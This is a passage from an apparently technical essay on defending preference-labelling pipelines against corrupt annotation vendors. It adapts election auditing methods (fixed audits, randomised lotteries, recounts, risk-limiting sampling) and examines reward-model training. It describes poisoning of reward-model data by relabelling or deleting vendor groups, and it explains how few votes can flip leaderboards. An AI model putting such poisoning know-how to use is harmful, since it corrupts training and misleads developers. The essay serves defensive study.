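The program can also protect a complete order if the developer uses one set of constraints for each pair of neighbours in the order instead of each rival. If audits have different fees, the objective becomes the total fee. If the budget is fixed at b audits, the developer can limit the sum of the x_i to b and find the largest lead that is sure to survive. With four audits in our example, that lead is 15.

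### A table of totals

When there are few options and not too many labels, the same thresholds allow a simpler exact method. Each threshold only needs to be zero or a damage value that occurs in the data. In the six-group example, each rival has seven possible thresholds, so there are 49 combinations to try.

Once the thresholds are fixed, leaving a group unaudited uses a fixed amount of each rival's limit, equal to the part of the group's damage above that rival's threshold. The limits are 249 for B and 259 for C. Setting both thresholds at 95 uses 190 of each limit, which leaves 59 for B and 69 for C.

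| Group | Cost against B | Cost against C |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 75 | 75 |
| G2 | 70 | 80 |
| G3 | 30 | 60 |
| G4 | 60 | 30 |
| G5 | 0 | 45 |
| G6 | 45 | 0 |

The developer wants to leave as many groups as possible unaudited without exceeding either allowance. Leaving G5 and G6 unaudited uses 45 of each allowance, and no other pair fits within both. To solve the problem in general, a computer goes through the groups one at a time and fills in a table that gives, for each pair of amounts used, the largest number of groups that can be left unaudited. With at most 65,000 cells, six groups and 49 pairs of thresholds, this takes at most about 19 million steps. With more options, the integer program soon becomes the better choice.

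### Building the list as you go

The integer program doesn't fit some attackers. If each group has its own price and the attacker has a budget, the version that allows buying fractions of groups can overstate the threat. Suppose two groups cost 6 each to corrupt, each would do 60 points of damage, and the attacker has 10 to spend. The attacker can buy only one group and do 60 points of damage, but could do 100 by buying fractions. If the winner's lead is 90, the program would require an unnecessary audit.

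*Algorithms for Implicit Hitting Set Problems* (Chandrasekaran, Karp and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that needs only a way to find attacks. The developer keeps a list of known attacks, initially empty. They find the smallest set of audits that stops every attack on the list, then look for an attack that gets past those audits. They add any such attack to the list and repeat until there are none left to find. The final set stops every attack, and no smaller set could, because fewer audits wouldn't stop even the attacks on the list.

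The list can stay short. In the six-group example, 14 pairs of groups can overturn A's win, but six of them are enough to prove that the developer needs four audits. These six are the three pairs within G1, G2 and G5 and the three within G3, G4 and G6. Stopping all three pairs within each trio takes two audits, for a total of four. The method still takes exponential time in the worst case, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that its speed in practice depends on which attack the search returns. They cite successful results on aligning several genomes.

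### How good is a simple rule of thumb?

Dey and colleagues also tested two quicker greedy rules. For each rival, the first rule lists the b groups where the winner has the largest lead over that rival. It then audits the b groups that appear on the most lists. The second rule chooses the same groups unless an attack could still succeed, in which case it picks b groups at random.

They generated 1,000 sets of votes, each with 12,000 voters in 12 equal groups and five options, and applied plurality, Borda and veto, which gives a point to every option except the voter's last choice. The attacker could delete all 12 − b groups that the defender left open. They report that the first rule was optimal more than 70% of the time. When it wasn't, a random choice succeeded about 5% of the time with six audits and six attacks.

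The 70% counts a result as "optimal" even if the rule failed, provided no other choice of audits would have worked, so the share of elections the rule protected may be lower. The problem was also small enough to solve exactly. Dey and colleagues used a brute-force search to find out whether a defence existed, and a developer with twelve vendors could do the same.

In the six-group example, the rule can fail if we rank groups by relabelling damage instead of by lead. With four audits, G1 and G2 are on the lists for both rivals and the other four groups are on one list each, so the rule has to break a tie to choose the last two. Only one of the six possible pairs, G3 and G4, protects A.

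The votes in the main experiment were uniformly random, so every ranking of the five options was equally likely. Real annotators' labels are unlikely to look like this. If one response is clearly better, most annotators will prefer it, and it will lead by much more than chance would produce. Under plurality with random votes, the winner leads the runner-up by an average of only about 33 votes in 12,000, a figure that follows from the model but that Dey and colleagues don't report. The random groups also differ only by chance, while real groups differ in size and in the prompts they see, and annotators at one vendor may share the same instructions and therefore the same biases.

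These differences could make real data easier or harder to protect, so the 70% figure is a poor guide to how well the rule would work on a labelling pipeline. We can learn almost nothing about relabelling from the experiment, because the margins are so small that an attacker who rewrites any one group of 1,000 votes can change the plurality winner. The only defence is to audit all twelve groups.

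A second set of votes was slightly more realistic, with 40% of voters putting one option first, 40% putting another first, and the rest voting at random. This resembles a comparison between two strong models and three weak ones, although the leaders are still almost tied. Only one rival is a serious threat, so the developer could do well by auditing the groups with the largest damages for that rival. The greedy rule, however, gives the three weak rivals just as much influence over which groups are audited.

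Yin and colleagues tested a different greedy rule on real votes from the 2002 French presidential election, with 16 candidates and six districts. The rule protected the districts where the winner had the largest lead over the next-best candidate there. It did much worse than their optimal defence, and the gap was wider than on random tallies. Some of the difference arose because the optimal defence could randomise its audits, but the result is still a reason to prefer an exact method when there is enough computing time to run one.

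### What the developer has to supply

All of these methods start from tallies for each group, so every label has to be stored with the group that produced it. For plurality, the developer needs the number of labels each option received from each group. For Borda, they need the points each option received from each group. For relabelling, they also need a limit on how many labels each group could have supplied. If a pipeline merges its vendors' labels before storing them, the developer can't run any of these calculations.

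The tallies may be slightly wrong even without an attack. Yin and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the tallies they used to plan their defences, and the plans still beat simpler ones in most cases. This suggests that the plans can tolerate clerical errors, but they may not tolerate changes by an attacker who has already altered some labels, because those changes will not be random.

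The developer also has to choose k, and the number of audits can depend heavily on it. In the six-group example, protecting A against relabelling takes no audits if k = 1 and four if k = 2. Those four leave only two groups open to attack, so they also protect A for any larger k. A problem of this size takes little computation to solve again, so a developer who is unsure of k can calculate the number of audits for several values and see where it jumps.

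Finally, the developer has to decide which outcomes must not change, such as the winner or the complete order. The developer may also want to protect the ranking on medical questions separately from the overall one. To do this, they add a second set of constraints to the integer program, with margins and damages calculated from the medical labels alone. The x_i stay the same because auditing a vendor covers all of its labels. If a single vendor supplied all the medical labels and the attacker can rewrite them, the audit set will always include that vendor, even if it is the smallest of the sixty.

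## Should the audits be fixed in advance, randomised, or chosen after the attack?

A sufficient set of audits keeps the ranking safe even if the developer publishes which groups will be audited. If no such set exists, fixed audits give no protection against an informed attacker, who can find a successful attack by sorting. In the six-group example, with relabelling and k = 2, four well-chosen audits make A's first place safe, but three fixed audits give no more protection than none.

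A developer who can run only three audits could choose the groups at random, so that the attacker has to guess which ones will be audited, or wait until after the attack to choose them.

### What a lottery adds

Suppose three groups each give 60 labels to A and 40 to B. A wins by 180 to 120, but if an attacker changes all the labels in any one group to B, B wins by 180 to 120. The developer can audit one group and the attacker can corrupt one.

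If the developer always audits group 1, an attacker who knows this corrupts group 2 and wins every time. If the developer instead picks one of the three groups with equal probability and keeps the choice secret, the attacker corrupts the audited group one time in three, and A survives in those cases. No other probabilities do better, because the three must add up to 1 and the attacker can corrupt the group least likely to be audited.

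The gain is larger in the six-group example, where the attacker needs two unaudited groups to displace A, and any pair except G5 and G6 is enough. With three audits, the developer's best random plan is to audit three randomly chosen groups from G1 to G4 with probability 2/3, and G5, G6 and one randomly chosen group from G1 to G4 with probability 1/3. Both groups in each of the fourteen dangerous pairs then go unaudited with probability 1/6, so A survives with probability 5/6 whichever pair the attacker picks. The table gives A's chance of surviving the best attack for each budget, as calculated here for the example.

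| Audits | Fixed and known | Every set equally likely | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 0% | 80% | 83% |
| 4 | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The simple lottery does almost as well as the best one here because the groups are so similar. But with four audits, the developer could choose a fixed set that guarantees the ranking survives, which the simple lottery does not, so it makes sense to look for such a set before randomising.

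Randomised audits are also less likely to stop every attack when attacks are repeated. If a developer buys labels in six weekly batches, ranks the options separately in each, and faces a new attack every week, a defence that works five times in six protects all six rankings only about a third of the time.

### Finding the best lottery

Yin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the probability of each audit but not which groups are drawn. Against an attacker who wants any change of winner, the developer loses nothing by revealing the probabilities as long as the draw stays secret, because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

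Let W(D, S) be 1 if the original winner survives when the developer audits set D and the attacker goes for set S, and 0 otherwise. Let x_D be the probability of auditing D. The best lottery maximises p subject to

p ≤ Σ_D x_D · W(D, S) for every possible attack S,

where the x_D are nonnegative and add up to 1. The value of p is the winner's chance of surviving the worst attack. In the three-group example, the constraints are p ≤ x_1, p ≤ x_2 and p ≤ x_3, so the best p is 1/3.

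Standard software solves this linear program quickly when it is small, but with sixty groups, ten audits and k = 5, it has 75 billion variables and more than five million constraints. Yin and colleagues therefore use a "double-oracle" method, which starts with a few audit sets and a few attacks and solves the game using only those choices. It then searches all possible choices for each side's best reply to the other's current lottery, adds any reply that improves that side's result, and solves again. When neither side can improve, the audit lottery is optimal for the full game.

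In the three-group example, the method might start with only "audit group 1" and "attack group 1", which makes the developer look safe. The attacker's best response is to switch to group 2, so the developer adds group 2 to the groups it might audit. The same happens with group 3, and the chance of survival settles at 1/3. In larger games, the method can often finish after considering only a small fraction of the possible audit sets.

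Finding the best replies is the difficult step. The attacker only has to sort when the audits are fixed, but against a lottery, one attack has to work against several audit sets at once. Yin and colleagues prove that deciding whether a single attack can beat every set in the lottery is NP-complete, even with two options.

In a small example from their proof, A leads B by one vote in each of groups 1, 2 and 3 but trails by two in group 4, so A wins by one and deleting any one of the first three groups produces a tie. Suppose the developer tosses a coin to decide whether to audit groups 3 and 4 or groups 1, 2 and 4. An attacker who wants to succeed either way has to delete group 3 and also either group 1 or group 2. In general, the attacker must choose at least one unaudited group for each possible audit set, which is the same hitting-set problem that the developer faced earlier.

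Yin and colleagues say this hardness makes the election less vulnerable by the traditional standard. But their objection to that standard applies here too, and they solve the attacker's problem with an integer program. The hardness matters more to the developer, who has to find the best attack to know how good the lottery is. A developer who stops early or uses only a quick approximate search may miss the best attack and calculate too high a value for p. Yin and colleagues use quick searches to save time but run the exact search before accepting an answer.

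### The experiments

Yin and colleagues tested their lotteries against deletion attacks on invented and real tallies. For the invented ones, they gave each option a random number of votes between 0 and 100 in each group, and averaged most results over 101 elections. They started from ten groups, four options, two audits and two deletions, and varied one of these numbers at a time.

The best lottery kept the winner in place more often than either of two baselines in every setting, usually by a wide margin. One baseline chose among all audit sets with equal probability. The other was the fixed greedy rule from the last section, which audits the groups where the winner leads by most. The greedy rule did especially badly on the French data, which had only 2,597 votes.

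The paper's third dataset covered the 12 largest districts in Michigan in the 2016 US presidential election, where only two candidates had enough votes to matter. The best lottery again clearly beat both baselines. This comparison is the most informative because, with two options, the fixed baseline is already the best possible fixed plan, auditing the groups with the largest damages. The lottery's advantage over it must therefore come from randomising rather than from a better choice of groups.

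All of these tests used deletion and few groups, so the advantage may not be the same size with sixty vendors and rewritten labels. The method still applies if W(D, S) records whether the winner survives relabelling.

A developer who chooses audits before the labels arrive also has to forecast the tallies, perhaps from a pilot or an earlier order. Yin and colleagues extend the linear program to a defender who knows only a probability distribution over possible tallies. They treated sixty possible sets of tallies as the true distribution, and the defender needed a sample of at most six to plan a nearly optimal defence. But the sets differed only by random noise, with a standard deviation of about three to four and a half votes. A forecast for a new set of responses could be much further off.

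### When the developer moves second

In *Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots*, the attacker alters the votes in up to k districts, and the defender then recounts up to b of them, restoring their true votes. The defender knows which districts the attacker altered and what the true counts were.

If b is at least k, the defender can recount every altered district and restore the true result, whatever the voting rule, number of options or margin. In the six-group example, protecting the complete order against relabelling takes six audits if they are fixed in advance, but only two recounts if they are chosen after the attack.

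Fewer than k recounts may be enough. After the developer recounts b altered groups, at most k − b groups are still false, so if the ranking can survive any attack on k − b groups, it doesn't matter which altered groups are recounted. In the six-group example, no single group can move A out of first place, so one recount is enough to keep A first after an attack on two groups, whereas fixed audits needed four.

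In this model, the developer never does worse by waiting. Suppose a fixed set D would have worked. The developer can leave every group unaudited, let the attacker act, and then recount whichever groups in D the attacker altered. Any groups that are still false lie outside D, and there are at most k of them, so by assumption they can't change the outcome. (This argument and the k − b rule are short derivations, not published theorems.)

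Most of the advantage of choosing audits after the attack comes from seeing which groups changed. If nobody attacks the six groups but the developer can't tell, they still have to rule out the possibility that two are corrupt, which takes the same four audits as before. If an attacker rewrites G1 and G2 and the developer happens to check those two first, two audits are enough, because k = 2 means no other group can be corrupt. Waiting therefore reduces the number of audits only if the developer has evidence of which groups are corrupt.

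### How a partial recount can elect the wrong option

A partial recount can produce a new false winner, as an earlier example showed, and that winner can even be the attacker's favourite. The paper gives an example of this with twelve districts, where the attacker can alter two and the defender can recount one. In our terms, the attacker wants C to win, and the true labels are:

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Groups 3–8, each | Groups 9–12, each | Total |
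|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The attacker moves all six of C's labels in group 1 to B, and A's three labels in group 2 to C. B now leads with ten labels, against six for A and three for C.

The defender can't restore A. Recounting group 2 leaves B ahead of A by ten to nine. Recounting group 1 gives C back its six labels. With the three taken from A, C has nine and wins. The defender in this model tries to elect the option with the most true support, and C has more than B, so the defender recounts group 1 and elects C, the attacker's favourite.

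The attacker could not have done this by moving labels only to C, so a developer can't assume that the attacker wants the option with suspicious gains. A developer who doesn't have to declare a winner is better off here, because they can report that two groups were altered and that one recount is not enough.

### How hard are these choices?

The difficulty of choosing the recounts depends on how the votes become a result. The paper considers plurality with all votes pooled, and plurality within each district followed by a vote among the districts:

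| | Votes pooled | One equal vote per district | Weighted vote per district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing recounts | NP-complete | in P | NP-complete |
| Choosing the attack | NP-hard | NP-complete | second level, complete |

The column for pooled votes is closest to ordinary preference data. Choosing the recounts is NP-complete with three options if the counts can be very large, and also with small counts if there are many options. A table of totals solves the problem when there are few options and the counts are modest, as with fixed audits. If a developer gave each vendor one equal vote, choosing the recounts would be easy, but the developer would lose all information about the size of each vendor's majority.

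Gowda, Misra and Patel (2020) prove that choosing recounts is W[2]-hard in the recount budget b for pooled votes and W[1]-hard for votes by district. So, as with fixed audits, a small b alone is unlikely to make the problem tractable in either case. Choosing the attack is W[1]-hard in k, even if the defender can't recount anything. But choosing recounts is tractable when there are few districts, because the defender can try every subset (only 4,096 for twelve groups).

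These results are less discouraging for a developer who can see the alterations, since only altered groups are worth recounting. If the attacker altered five groups and the developer can recount up to three, there are 26 possible choices, including no recount, however many honest groups there are.

When the attacker only moves votes to a favourite, the defender can also use a fast approximation. For each option that truly had more support than the favourite, the defender tries recounting the districts that would most improve that option's position against the favourite, and keeps the best result. The resulting winner has at least half as many true votes as the best winner the defender could have restored. No fast method can guarantee a better fraction unless P = NP.

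### An attack that survives every response

Dey and colleagues study the attacker's side of a similar game, in which the attacker deletes groups instead of altering their votes. The attacker chooses k groups to delete, and the defender then saves up to b groups. The attack problem is to decide whether some choice of k groups changes the outcome whichever groups the defender saves.

The attack problem is W[1]-hard even when both k and b are parameters, although the same problem with fixed audits is then tractable. The proof uses cliques, which are sets of points in a graph where a line joins every two points. It creates a group for each point and a rival for each line, and sets the tallies so that a rival overtakes the winner only if both groups at the ends of its line stay deleted. The attacker deletes k groups, and the defender can restore all but two of them. If any two deleted groups have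 no line between them, the defender restores the others and the winner survives. The attack therefore works only if the k groups form a clique, and finding a clique of a given size is a standard hard problem.

The computation may not much hinder an attacker who faces an actual vendor list. With sixty groups, k = 5 and b = 3, there are about 5.5 million possible attacks and 26 possible responses to each, or about 140 million counts, which a laptop can do. The theorem concerns how the work grows as k and b increase, so it is a poor reason to leave groups unaudited.

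### Sampling labels instead of auditing groups

The audits discussed so far each cover a whole group. Election officials use risk-limiting audits, which check randomly chosen ballots from the whole election. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, describe two kinds. In a ballot-polling audit, officials read randomly chosen paper ballots and treat them as evidence for or against the reported result. In a ballot-level comparison audit, they compare each chosen paper ballot with its digital record. Both kinds continue until the evidence for the reported result is strong enough or officials resort to a full manual count.

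The developer, or election official, sets a risk limit such as 5%. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit may confirm that winner at most 5% of the time. *MERGE* (2024) states that this limit must hold however the attacker arranged the false records and whatever margin they created, provided that the attacker commits to the records before anyone draws the sample.

A simple version for the six groups illustrates the calculation. The delivered labels put A ahead of B by 250 and of C by 260. One false label can shift a lead by at most two, so if A is not the true winner, at least 125 of the 600 labels must be false. The developer draws 13 labels at random, allowing repeats, and compares each with its original. If all 13 match, the developer confirms A, and otherwise checks everything. If A is not the true winner, the chance of 13 matches is at most

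(475/600)¹³ ≈ 4.8%.

Thirteen checks therefore replace four full group audits, or 400 labels, though with a 5% risk instead of certainty. They also require no assumption about k, because the calculation holds even if all six groups are corrupt.

The cost rises steeply when the options are close. B leads C by only 10, which five false labels could account for, and ruling that out at the same risk limit takes about 360 checks without a mismatch. A risk-limiting audit can confirm A cheaply, but the complete order remains expensive. (Practical tests allow for a few mismatches and keep sampling rather than going straight to a full check.)

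Sampling single labels is also a better way to find corrupt groups. If five of sixty equal vendors are corrupt, ten random vendor audits have a 61% chance of including at least one of them, and it takes 27 audits to reach 95%. If all the labels from the corrupt vendors are false, 35 randomly chosen labels give a 95% chance of finding a false one. If half are false, it takes 71.

Scoring rules need only one check for each lead that matters. For more complicated rules, Blom and colleagues' method generates "assertions", comparisons between options that, if all true, rule out every other winner. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections* (2023) applies the idea to rules based on head-to-head contests. When one option beats all the others, confirming that it won usually takes about as many ballots as auditing the same votes under instant-runoff voting, which is already practical. Audits were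 generally impractical for some of the other rules the paper examines.

### What sampling would need from annotation data

A labelling pipeline usually has no equivalent of an election's paper ballots. To run a risk-limiting audit, the developer would need a list of every label that should exist, from a source the attacker can't edit, so that the sample covers the whole dataset. Election auditors call this list a manifest. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) describes picking a batch with probability proportional to its recorded size, then picking a ballot at random from that batch. A developer could sample vendors' batches of labels the same way, taking the sizes from contracts or task logs.

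The developer also needs a trustworthy original for each sampled label, such as a copy that the annotator's device signed before the vendor received it. If the original is missing, the developer should count the label as a mismatch, since otherwise a vendor could hide false labels by losing the originals. The 2026 design treats sampled ballots that have no identifying label in a similar way.

If the annotators themselves lied, the signed copy is as false as the delivered label. The developer could ask other people to judge the same responses, but they may sincerely disagree with the original annotators, and the simple test above would treat every disagreement as tampering. Whether any audit can recover a group's true preferences is a separate problem that affects all three timings.

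The developer must freeze the delivered labels before drawing the sample, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset. Otherwise someone who learns which labels are in the sample could correct those and leave the rest false.

### Choosing a timing for a labelling pipeline

Fixed audits are best suited to corruption that nobody can undo. *Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots* notes that a recount is little use if someone bribed the voters or burned down the polling station. Likewise, if a manager pays annotators to lie, there are no honest labels to restore. The developer has to prevent the corruption, perhaps by supervising the work at certain sites, but the attacker may well notice the supervisors and go elsewhere. Choosing groups at random gives little protection once the attacker can see which were chosen, so the developer needs a fixed set that is sufficient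 on its own.

Randomising the audits makes more sense when the labels can be checked after delivery but the developer can't afford to audit a sufficient set of groups. The developer can then draw the groups after the labels arrive, so the attacker can't find out beforehand which ones will be audited. If originals exist for single labels, though, a risk-limiting audit is probably a better use of the money, because it needs no limit on k and is likely to be much cheaper when the leading option is well ahead.

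Recounting is the natural choice when the developer knows which groups are corrupt. For example, if a vendor discloses a break-in, the developer can pay honest annotators to repeat that vendor's work. Recounting is less useful when the developer already holds a trusted copy of every label, because they can use the copies instead.

A developer might combine these approaches by supervising the groups whose labels would be impossible to restore, sampling labels from all the others, and recounting any group whose sample contains false ones. The 2019 paper leaves open how best to divide a budget between protection before an attack and recounts after it. For training data, checks made after an attack are best finished before the developer fits a reward model, because finding false labels later means fitting it again.

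## Does the guarantee survive when the labels train a reward model?

The sorting test works because every group adds a fixed number of points to each option's total. Training a reward model instead finds the scores that best fit all the labels at once, so the effect of one group's labels can depend on the other groups' labels. In one case, though, the fitted scores rank the options in the same order as a plain count of wins, so the test applies unchanged.

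### When fitting amounts to counting wins

A Bradley–Terry fit to unlimited comparisons ranks options in Borda order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for pairs picked uniformly at random. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, give a version for finite data that requires only an equal number of comparisons for every pair. Sports statisticians know the same fact from leagues where every team plays every other equally often, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* calls it a familiar result.

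The earlier reasoning carries over to finite data. Suppose annotators compare every pair of options s times. Let W_j be the number of comparisons that option j wins, r_j its fitted score, and σ(r_j − r_l) the predicted chance that j beats l. At the best fit, predicted wins again equal actual wins:

W_j = s × (the sum of σ(r_j − r_l) over every other option l).

Adding s/2 to both sides treats each option as if it had also played itself s times and won half. The sum then includes j, so the right-hand side is the same function of the score for every option. This function rises with the score, so the option with more wins always has the higher score. A developer can also add a small penalty on large scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do, to keep an unbeaten option's score from growing without limit. This adds a term proportional to r_j on the right, and the argument still holds.

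An attacker who relabels groups changes which option wins a comparison, but not which pairs the annotators compared, so the comparisons stay balanced. The developer can therefore run the sorting test on the win totals, and any set of audits that passes also protects the order of the fitted scores. This holds for a leaderboard of models or a fixed list of responses to one prompt, as long as each option has its own free score.

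Deleting a group can leave some pairs compared more often than others. Suppose one vendor collects the choices of the first section's nineteen annotators between A and B, another collects their choices between B and C, and a third between A and C. With all the labels, C has 21 wins, B has 20 and A has 16, so the fit puts C first. If an attacker deletes the labels from the vendor that compared A with C, B beats each of the others ten to nine in the remaining labels, and the fit puts B first. A developer can avoid this by having every group compare every pair equally often, because deleting a whole group then leaves the remaining comparisons balanced.

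### Uneven comparisons

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting reward depends on which pairs annotators compare whenever their preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. An attacker who controls which pairs annotators receive could therefore change a ranking without any false labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also warns that contributors can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to supply. An audit that only checks whether labels are genuine would not detect either kind of influence.

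Uneven comparisons also make the sorting test unsafe against relabelling. Suppose annotators compare A and B only with C, never with each other. A has won 179 of its 200 comparisons with C, and B has won 80 of its 100. In a chain like this, an option's fitted lead over C is the logarithm of its odds of beating C, so A leads C by ln(179/21) = 2.14 and B leads C by ln(80/20) = 1.39. This puts A ahead of B by 0.76.

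Two unaudited groups each supplied five of C's twenty wins over B and no other labels. If either group switches its five labels, B's record against C becomes 85 to 15 and B's score rises by 0.35. Two such increases sum to 0.70, which is less than A's lead of 0.76, so A would pass the sorting test. But if both groups switch, B's record becomes 90 to 10, its score rises by 0.81, and it overtakes A.

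The developer can repair this by giving every pair the same total weight, so that each label on a pair with N labels counts for 1/N. The weighted fit then ranks options by their average share of wins, and the damages from relabelling add up again, by the same proof as before. This repair is a derivation, not a published result. The repair needs at least one comparison for every pair, which the example doesn't have. It also gives a lot of influence to anyone who labels a rarely compared pair, since one label on a pair with ten comparisons counts as much as ten labels on a pair with a hundred. The developer might end up auditing a small vendor mainly because it labelled rarely compared pairs.

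### How few votes can change a leaderboard

An earlier section mentioned that dropping a tiny share of votes can change the leader on Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues ran the same test on several other leaderboards:

| Leaderboard, human votes | Total votes | Votes removed to change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
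| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 |

Rankings based on human votes and rankings based on AI judges showed no consistent difference in fragility. In a ranking of basketball teams, 17 of 109,892 games were enough to change the leader, so the weakness isn't unique to AI.

The two votes removed from Chatbot Arena were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, one to the 43rd-ranked model and one to the 45th. Removing them moved it from second place to first. Such upsets matter so much because of the equation for predicted wins. If the fit gives a model a 95% chance of winning a comparison that it lost, removing the comparison takes away 0.95 predicted wins and no actual ones, so the model's score has to rise. Removing a loss to an equal opponent takes away only 0.5 predicted wins. In a plain count of wins, removing a loss wouldn't change the model's own total.

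The result came from a close contest rather than a shortage of votes on GPT-4-1106-preview, which had taken part in more comparisons than any other model. Hays and colleagues report that, when they wrote, the top model on the same site (by then called Arena) won only 58% of its comparisons with the model in 20th place. An attacker who controls even a small group of users on such a site could probably change the leader, and a developer who wants to guarantee first place may have to audit almost everyone.

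A company can also climb a leaderboard without tampering with votes, by entering several copies of the same model. Each copy collects its own votes, which gives the company another chance at a lucky score. In simulations by Hays and colleagues, based on Arena data, one extra copy raised some models by about eight places on average on certain specialised leaderboards. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem in reward models, where adding near-duplicates of a response can change the scores of the others. Auditing labels doesn't prevent either problem, because all the labels are true.

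### Thousands of prompts, two responses each

Preference data for a language model usually consists of many prompts, each with two responses and often only one label, unlike the data behind a leaderboard. For a single ranking of two options, the developer's best choice was always to audit the groups with the largest damages. But here one set of audits has to protect thousands of these small rankings.

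If the reward model gives every response a separate score and only one group labelled a prompt, that group can reverse the order of the prompt's two responses on its own. To protect all such prompts, the developer has to audit every group that labelled one. If the developer can audit only b groups, choosing the b groups that labelled the most of these prompts protects as many of them as possible.

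Extra labels help if they come from different groups. When r groups each give one label and all agree, each corrupt group cuts the winner's lead by two, so the order survives any k corrupt groups without audits if r is at least 2k + 1. Protecting against two corrupt vendors therefore takes five labels per prompt instead of one, and all five must agree. If they split four to one, an attacker who corrupts two of the four can reverse the result.

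Three labels per prompt cost less but can force the developer to audit most of the groups. Suppose k = 2 and three groups all prefer the same response. Any two of them can reverse the order, so the developer has to audit at least two of the three. If sixty vendors share the prompts at random, almost every pair will label some prompt together once the dataset is large, and the developer would then have to audit all but one vendor. Sorting the vendors into twenty fixed trios, each with its own prompts, cuts the audits to forty.

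In general, finding the fewest audits is again as hard as vertex cover, even with two responses per prompt. To see this, take any drawing of points and lines, and create a group for each point plus one extra group, z. For each line, create a prompt that z and the groups at the two ends of the line label once each, all preferring the same response. Add one more prompt that only z labels. The developer has to audit z because of that last prompt. An attacker with k = 2 can then reverse another prompt only by corrupting both ends of its line, so the remaining audits must touch every line. (This proof, too, is derived here.)

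Sixty groups form only 1,770 pairs, so when k = 2 the list of dangerous pairs stays short, however many prompts there are. The bigger problem is that protecting every prompt may take more audits than the developer can pay for, even if software finds the smallest number that would work.

### When labels affect other prompts

A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so a label on one prompt can change the ranking on another.

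An extreme example is a reward model with a single adjustable weight, which multiplies the length of the response. Suppose that in every comparison one response is one unit longer than the other. The fitted weight is then positive exactly when the longer response wins most of the comparisons. If all 60 labels on medical prompts and 70 of 100 labels on cooking prompts favour the shorter response, the model scores shorter responses higher everywhere. But a vendor that supplied all the cooking labels can make all 100 favour the longer response, and the model will then score longer medical answers higher too, even if every medical label was audited.

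Sharing parameters can also protect a prompt. In the same example, one false medical label would change nothing, because the other labels outweigh it. Choosing audits to protect each prompt separately may therefore add some that are unnecessary for the reward model and miss some that are necessary.

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the effect of losing a large block of labels, though they weren't studying an attack. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged about half the comparisons by helpfulness and the rest by harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

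| Training labels | Jailbreak prompts where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |

Suppose two vendors had each labelled half of the dataset. An attacker who deleted the harmlessness vendor's labels would have doubled the failure rate on jailbreaks, even though those prompts came from outside the dataset. Similarly, experiments in *SAFER* found that flipping a small, deliberately chosen share of training labels lowered a reward model's safety score on a separate benchmark.

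Even checking a proposed set of audits may be hard once labels interact through a reward model. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Each corrupt group then shifts the feature totals by a list of numbers, one per feature, and the shifts of different groups still add up. But whether two responses swap places can depend on all the totals together, so the developer can no longer give each group a single damage figure and check the audits by sorting the groups. The NP-hardness result from Yang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, covers such models, but for steering training to a particular target rather than reversing a ranking. It therefore suggests that checking may be hard here but doesn't prove it. If checking is NP-hard, choosing the audits could be as hard as it was against an attacker with a budget and separate prices.

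In a neural network, the effect of a flipped label also depends on the parameters at that point in training. Two training runs on identical labels can order a close pair of responses differently if they use different random seeds. A developer could fix the seed and simulate deletion by retraining without each possible set of corrupt groups, which takes 1,225 runs for fifty unaudited vendors and k = 2. That may be practical for a small reward model. Retraining on every possible relabelling is not, because a vendor with 1,000 comparisons can return 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sets of labels.

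### Guarantees for the trained model

Other researchers have tried to limit the damage during training instead of choosing whom to audit. Their guarantees differ in what they assume about the corruption and in what they protect:

| Approach | Assumption | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption-robust RLHF | at most a fraction ε of samples is corrupt, and clean data covers the important behaviour | a limit on lost performance | very heavy computation |
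| Trimming | at most K flipped labels and a simple model | a limit on how far the model's weights move | loss of the K most influential comparisons |
| Reliability weighting | annotators err at random, at steady rates | correct estimates of those rates | no protection from a selective liar |
| Partition and vote | at most k corrupt groups, each confined to one part of the data | no change in any order with a large enough lead | less data for each model |

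Corruption-robust RLHF fits the group attack quite well, because it assumes the attacker can change the corrupt samples in any way. If two of sixty equal-sized vendors are corrupt, the corrupt fraction of the samples, ε, is 3.3%. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) models games with linear rewards in which several agents have different preferences. It measures failure by how much an agent could gain if it alone changed its strategy. This gain is at most roughly proportional to ε if the clean data covers every relevant strategy, and at most proportional to √ε if coverage is weaker.

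Both methods are computationally intractable, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster one that finds a looser kind of equilibrium, with the same √ε limit on lost performance. Because of the square root, a small corrupt share allows a disproportionately large loss. Two corrupt vendors out of sixty give √ε = 0.18 and two out of six give 0.58, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem. More importantly for a ranking, any two options can still swap places within this limit if their values are close enough.

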